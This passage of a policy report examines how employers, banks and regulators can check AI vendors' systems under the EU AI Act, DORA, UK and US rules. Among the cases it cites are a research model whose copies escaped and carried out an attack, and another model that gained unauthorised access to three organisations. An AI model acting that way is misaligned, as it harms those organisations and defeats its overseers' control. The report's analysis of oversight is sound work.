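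A vendor could instead prove each live answer mathematically. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. For an employer with 1,000 applicants a year, that is $64, which is very little for decisions about people's jobs, but the proofs would fill about 140 gigabytes. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes a cheaper approach, in which an auditor later checks the vendor's records to confirm that its answers came from the model it had certified as fair.

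The proof also has to cover the calculation that customers get. Ordinary language models use rounded decimals, and the last digits can vary from one run to the next. Sable and FlashProve avoid this by converting the model to whole numbers, which changes it slightly. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. If a vendor proved results for the whole-number version but served customers the original, the proof would cover a similar model, not the one customers use. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) is trying to prove answers from live services without changing how they run, but his longest reported proof is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

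Few hiring vendors are likely to offer any of this soon. Until they do, the employer can get the individual scores of 50 applications from the enclave and submit the same 50 to the live tool. If the tool always gives the same application the same score, any difference means the employer is not using the version that passed. The employer would have to replace those 50 applications before the next test, because the vendor will have seen them.

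## Giving regulators access to the vendor

A vendor can refuse to give an employer a test account or to run its tool in an enclave, but it can't refuse a government as easily. An access regime is a set of legal rules on who may inspect a vendor's system, for what purpose and under what safeguards. Under some regimes, a public authority inspects the system, so the buyer needs no access of its own. Others require the vendor to give its customers rights that few of them could have negotiated.

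### Inspecting a hiring tool in the EU

Every EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale comply with EU law. The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out their powers over high-risk AI systems. The vendor must give them full access, as far as their task requires, to its documentation and the data it used to train, validate and test the system. An authority that investigated the ranking tool could find out whether the vendor had trained it mostly on people with unbroken careers, which the employer cannot check.

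Source code is harder to get. The authority has to give reasons, it must need the code to judge whether the system complies, and it must have exhausted the checks it can make with the vendor's data and documents or found them insufficient. Article 74 doesn't mention the model's weights, although a machine-learning tool's penalty for career breaks would be in the weights rather than the code. A vendor could argue that it doesn't have to hand over the weights, and the authority would then have to rely on its general powers over products.

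Those general powers are useful on their own. EU product law lets the authorities make unannounced inspections and obtain products under a cover identity, and Article 74 lets them do both remotely. An inspector could pose as an employer, subscribe to the ranking tool and submit a few thousand CVs. The vendor could not treat those CVs differently unless it realised that the customer was an inspector.

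In July 2026, the EU changed which authorities oversee which AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, has sole authority over most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. If the employer's vendor rents its model from another company, the national authority oversees the tool. When that authority can't finish an investigation because it lacks information about the rented model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply within 30 days whatever information it considers relevant. The authority can therefore learn more about the model than the employer can, and perhaps more than the vendor can.

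No authority can enforce the high-risk rules on hiring tools before they start in December 2027.

### Opening a general-purpose model

The AI Office's powers over developers of general-purpose models are already in force. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation these developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess whether they comply. Each request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

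The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It can do this to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most capable models might cause. It can appoint independent experts to do the work.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask a model's developer for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and for the ability to inspect and alter the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what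 the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions.

These terms are much stronger than the ones OpenAI agreed to for the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which the investigators could not query the main model or search the data themselves. The Commission also chooses the experts, and must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert but can't choose the replacement.

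### Documents for firms that build on a model

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives rights to companies rather than inspectors. A developer of a general-purpose model must provide information to any firm that intends to build the model into an AI system. The information must be enough for the firm to understand well what the model can and cannot do, and to meet its own duties under the AI Act.

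artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its release date, and the type and origin of the training data. The list doesn't include test results. A developer must record its evaluation results in a separate, fuller set of documents, but it owes those only to the authorities, on request.

The right belongs to the employer's vendor, and the employer gets only what the vendor passes on, plus a public summary of the training data. An employer that built its own scoring system on a rented model would have the right itself. But the developer of a free, open-source model with public weights doesn't have to provide either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risks. An employer that downloads such a model to gain control of it may therefore have less documentation than one that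 rents a model.

### The first requests

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where talks are not enough. Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include ordering a developer to withdraw a model and fining it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

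The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes that the requests were not as simple as their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that they went to more than 30 developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

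In October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned two incidents from the summer: the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

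These are all requests for information. An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to follow them with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. It also points out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, such as how much computing power they used.

The Commission may not have the authority to go that far in these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The doubt probably comes from the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model whose copies carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If that exclusion applies, regulators have strong powers over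 a model that customers can already test, but weaker powers over a more dangerous model that nobody outside the company can reach.

### Compulsory audit rights for banks

Financial regulators have dealt with powerful suppliers for longer. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It is meant to keep these firms running when their own technology or a supplier's fails.

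DORA requires banks' technology contracts to include terms that other buyers have to negotiate. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank, its chosen auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must give notice of developments that could materially affect its service, and the contract must allow a transition period if the bank leaves. If an audit would interfere with other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

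A small bank could not afford to audit a cloud company, just as the employer could not afford to audit its vendor. The rules under DORA therefore allow pooled audits, in which several customers of one supplier share an audit team and its cost. Banks may also use certificates and the supplier's own audit reports, but for critical functions they must not rely on these alone over time.

DORA also lets the three EU financial authorities directly oversee suppliers that much of the financial system depends on. In November 2025 they named the first 19, which include the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but no company known mainly for developing AI models. One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each supplier and can demand information and inspect premises. If the supplier doesn't cooperate, that authority can impose daily penalties of up to 1% of the supplier's average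 daily worldwide turnover for at most six months.

However, the authority can only recommend changes. The vendor has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. It has a reason to comply because, if the risk remains, national regulators can order banks to suspend the service or end the contract as a last resort.

DORA would help a bank much more with its credit-scoring system than with a hiring tool, because credit scoring is more likely to support a function that counts as critical or important. A function meets that test if its failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or compliance with its licence. A hiring tool could reject every applicant with a career break for months without stopping the bank from lending. A vendor could also update a scoring model in a way that makes it less fair without interrupting the service, and might not think the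 change worth reporting.

### Critical suppliers in Britain and the American gap

The UK's scheme for critical third parties started in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The Bank of England and two other regulators can then demand information, commission expert reports, give orders and ultimately stop the supplier from serving financial firms. The scheme's weakness so far has been that regulators can't use these powers until the Treasury designates a supplier. In January 2026 a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any, a year after the rules took effect.

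In the United States, federal bank regulators can examine companies that perform services for banks. An examiner may therefore see code that a vendor withholds from the bank.

Credit unions, which are customer-owned banks, lack this protection. GAO reported in May 2025 that their regulator, the National Credit Union Administration, has no authority to examine outside technology suppliers, even though credit unions increasingly rely on them for AI. GAO repeated its 2015 recommendation that Congress consider granting this power. It also found the regulator's guidance on model risk limited in scope and detail. If a credit union and a bank bought the same lending model, only the bank's regulator could ask the vendor how it works. Credit unions tend to be small, so they are among the buyers least able to find out for themselves.

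### Researchers and large platforms

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers can apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study systemic risks, such as effects on fundamental rights. A national official checks that applicants belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish their results free of charge.

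The platform can object that it doesn't have the data, or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide what the researchers need.

LinkedIn is among the platforms covered, so researchers could apply to study whether its job recommendations disadvantage women returning from parental leave. They could not apply to study the employer's ranking tool, because it isn't a platform. Even for platforms, the law has to be enforced. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

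### What the buyer hears

A regulator can inspect a vendor thoroughly without the buyer learning anything. *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. When the Commission opens a case against a model developer, the developer can see the evidence. A firm that builds on the model can complain and give its views before the Commission closes the resulting case, but a company that only uses the finished product can do neither.

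The employer can still submit a complaint. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool for any person or company. Whistleblowers and firms that build on models have separate channels. But the employer has no right to see an investigation's findings. It would normally hear about a problem from the vendor, which must inform buyers, where applicable, if it has to correct or withdraw a high-risk system. If an inspection finds nothing wrong, the employer may never know that it took place, so it can't tell whether the tool passed or was never examined.

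Financial regulators pass on more:

| Regime | Who inspects | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | National authorities or the AI Office | Mostly what the vendor reports about a correction or withdrawal |
| **DORA** | The bank, its auditor and financial authorities | Its own audit's findings, and the risks behind official recommendations to a designated supplier |
| **UK scheme** | Financial regulators | Incidents that affect it, and what it needs to manage its risks, both from the supplier |
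| **US bank examinations** | Federal bank regulators | The open part of the report, if it was already a client |
| **Digital Services Act, Article 40** | Approved researchers | Whatever the researchers publish |

In the US, bank regulators automatically send their inspection report on a supplier to its client banks if the supplier gets a poor rating. Otherwise, client banks can request it. A bank still deciding whether to buy generally can't get the report, though it would benefit most from it. An AI authority could do better by publishing a short notice after each inspection, listing the product, version, date, questions asked and result. The notice wouldn't reveal any trade secrets, and an employer could use it to check whether the inspected version is the one it uses.

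### Secrets, staff and foreign vendors

Vendors can object that an inspector may leak their secrets, but the law already requires regulators to keep these confidential, and the Commission must check its experts' security arrangements before appointing them. The more common problem may be vendors that claim secrecy to delay an inspection. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), such claims make the AI Act harder to enforce.

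The security objection is stronger. If a developer gives a regulator a copy of its weights, they could be stolen from the regulator as well as from the developer. The Commission can avoid this risk by working on the developer's own computers or in an enclave. Inspection also has limits that better security would not fix. British officials had access to Huawei's source code for years but could not confirm that it matched the software on the equipment in use.

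A staff shortage will probably limit regulators more than either objection. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If six of them worked for two months on each model, the unit could finish 36 evaluations a year, or about one for each developer that received the August requests. That would leave no time for other work, and some developers release several models a year. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030.

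National authorities, which will handle most hiring tools, may be less prepared. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point. The AI Office can at least recover its costs from companies that break the rules on the AI systems it supervises, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*. This does not cover inspections that find no violations.

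Many vendors are outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still applies to them if they sell there. Enforcement is harder, because a European inspector can't simply inspect an office in California. Under DORA, a foreign supplier designated as critical must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms may not use it. This works when the vendor needs the European market. A small vendor with few European customers might leave instead, and those customers would have to find another tool.

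Buyers may also stop checking once they know that a regulator inspects the vendor. But an inspection, like an independent audit, tests the vendor's product, not how a particular employer uses it. Two existing rules would suit AI products. DORA keeps banks fully responsible for services they buy, and the UK bars designated suppliers from suggesting that their status amounts to official approval.

### When a vendor has more to lose

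All these regimes still rely on the vendor to hand over what regulators need. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, argues that this makes them unreliable where they matter most. He places threats on a scale from harm to a single user, through deliberate misuse, to AI systems that take serious actions nobody authorised, and he thinks governance has to work across the whole scale at once. But existing systems, including the EU's, rely on the developer's cooperation to reach the AI, and that cooperation becomes less dependable as the threat grows.

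Sawaf's main example is the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs for six months, which none of them did. This is weak evidence about regulators, because the letter had no legal force. Sawaf also gives bank supervision as an example of outsiders successfully overseeing what happens inside a company, and banks cooperate because they have to.

His argument is more convincing as a point about incentives. Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion discovers a fault and has a 10% chance of being caught if it hides it. The largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so the expected fine is €30 million. If disclosure would cost €20 million, the developer does better by telling the regulator. If disclosure would delay a new model and cost €2 billion, hiding the fault would save money even if the developer were certain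 to get the maximum fine.

The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which is a greater threat the more valuable the model is. But the Commission would have to be willing to withdraw a product that thousands of European companies use every day. If those companies had never practiced working without the model, they would probably lobby for the vendor.

Sawaf proposes a separate oversight layer that connects to the AI system while it runs but is outside the developer's control. Public authorities could see the system's behaviour and inspect the layer's judgments, so they would depend less on what developers choose to report. But developers would have to connect the layer and send all the system's traffic through it, and requiring this would take the same legal force as an inspection. The layer also seems excessive for a hiring tool, because an authority could find the tool's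 worst faults by using a cover identity and submitting enough CVs.

### A file on every system an agency uses

When the buyer is a public body, the law can require it to keep records that others can review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in official decisions. The dossier would record what the system is for, how the agency has evaluated and monitored it, and which versions the agency has used.

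Caputo adds two rules that would give the dossier legal weight. If a new version of the system effectively amends the rule the agency is applying, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule. Courts would also base their deference on whether an agency had audited its system against set standards, rather than on its general expertise, so an agency that skipped the audit would find its decisions harder to defend.

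A dossier would have exposed the problem with the Houston teachers' scores early, because its evaluations page would have been blank from the first year and a teacher's lawyer could have asked why.

The dossier can contain only what the agency knows. If the vendor updates a hosted system without telling the agency, the record of versions will be wrong and the agency won't know that it should have started a new process. Agencies can also end up producing paperwork for its own sake. Caputo describes a revision of one US air pollution limit that took three years and drew 700,000 public comments. He expects dossiers to be cheaper because one evaluation can support thousands of decisions. Agencies could start with the 445 uses of AI that they have classed as high-impact.

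A narrower EU requirement will apply from December 2027. Public bodies and some private buyers, such as lenders that use credit scoring, will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before they first use it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. The buyer will need the vendor's help with some of the answers, and the best time to ask is before signing the contract.
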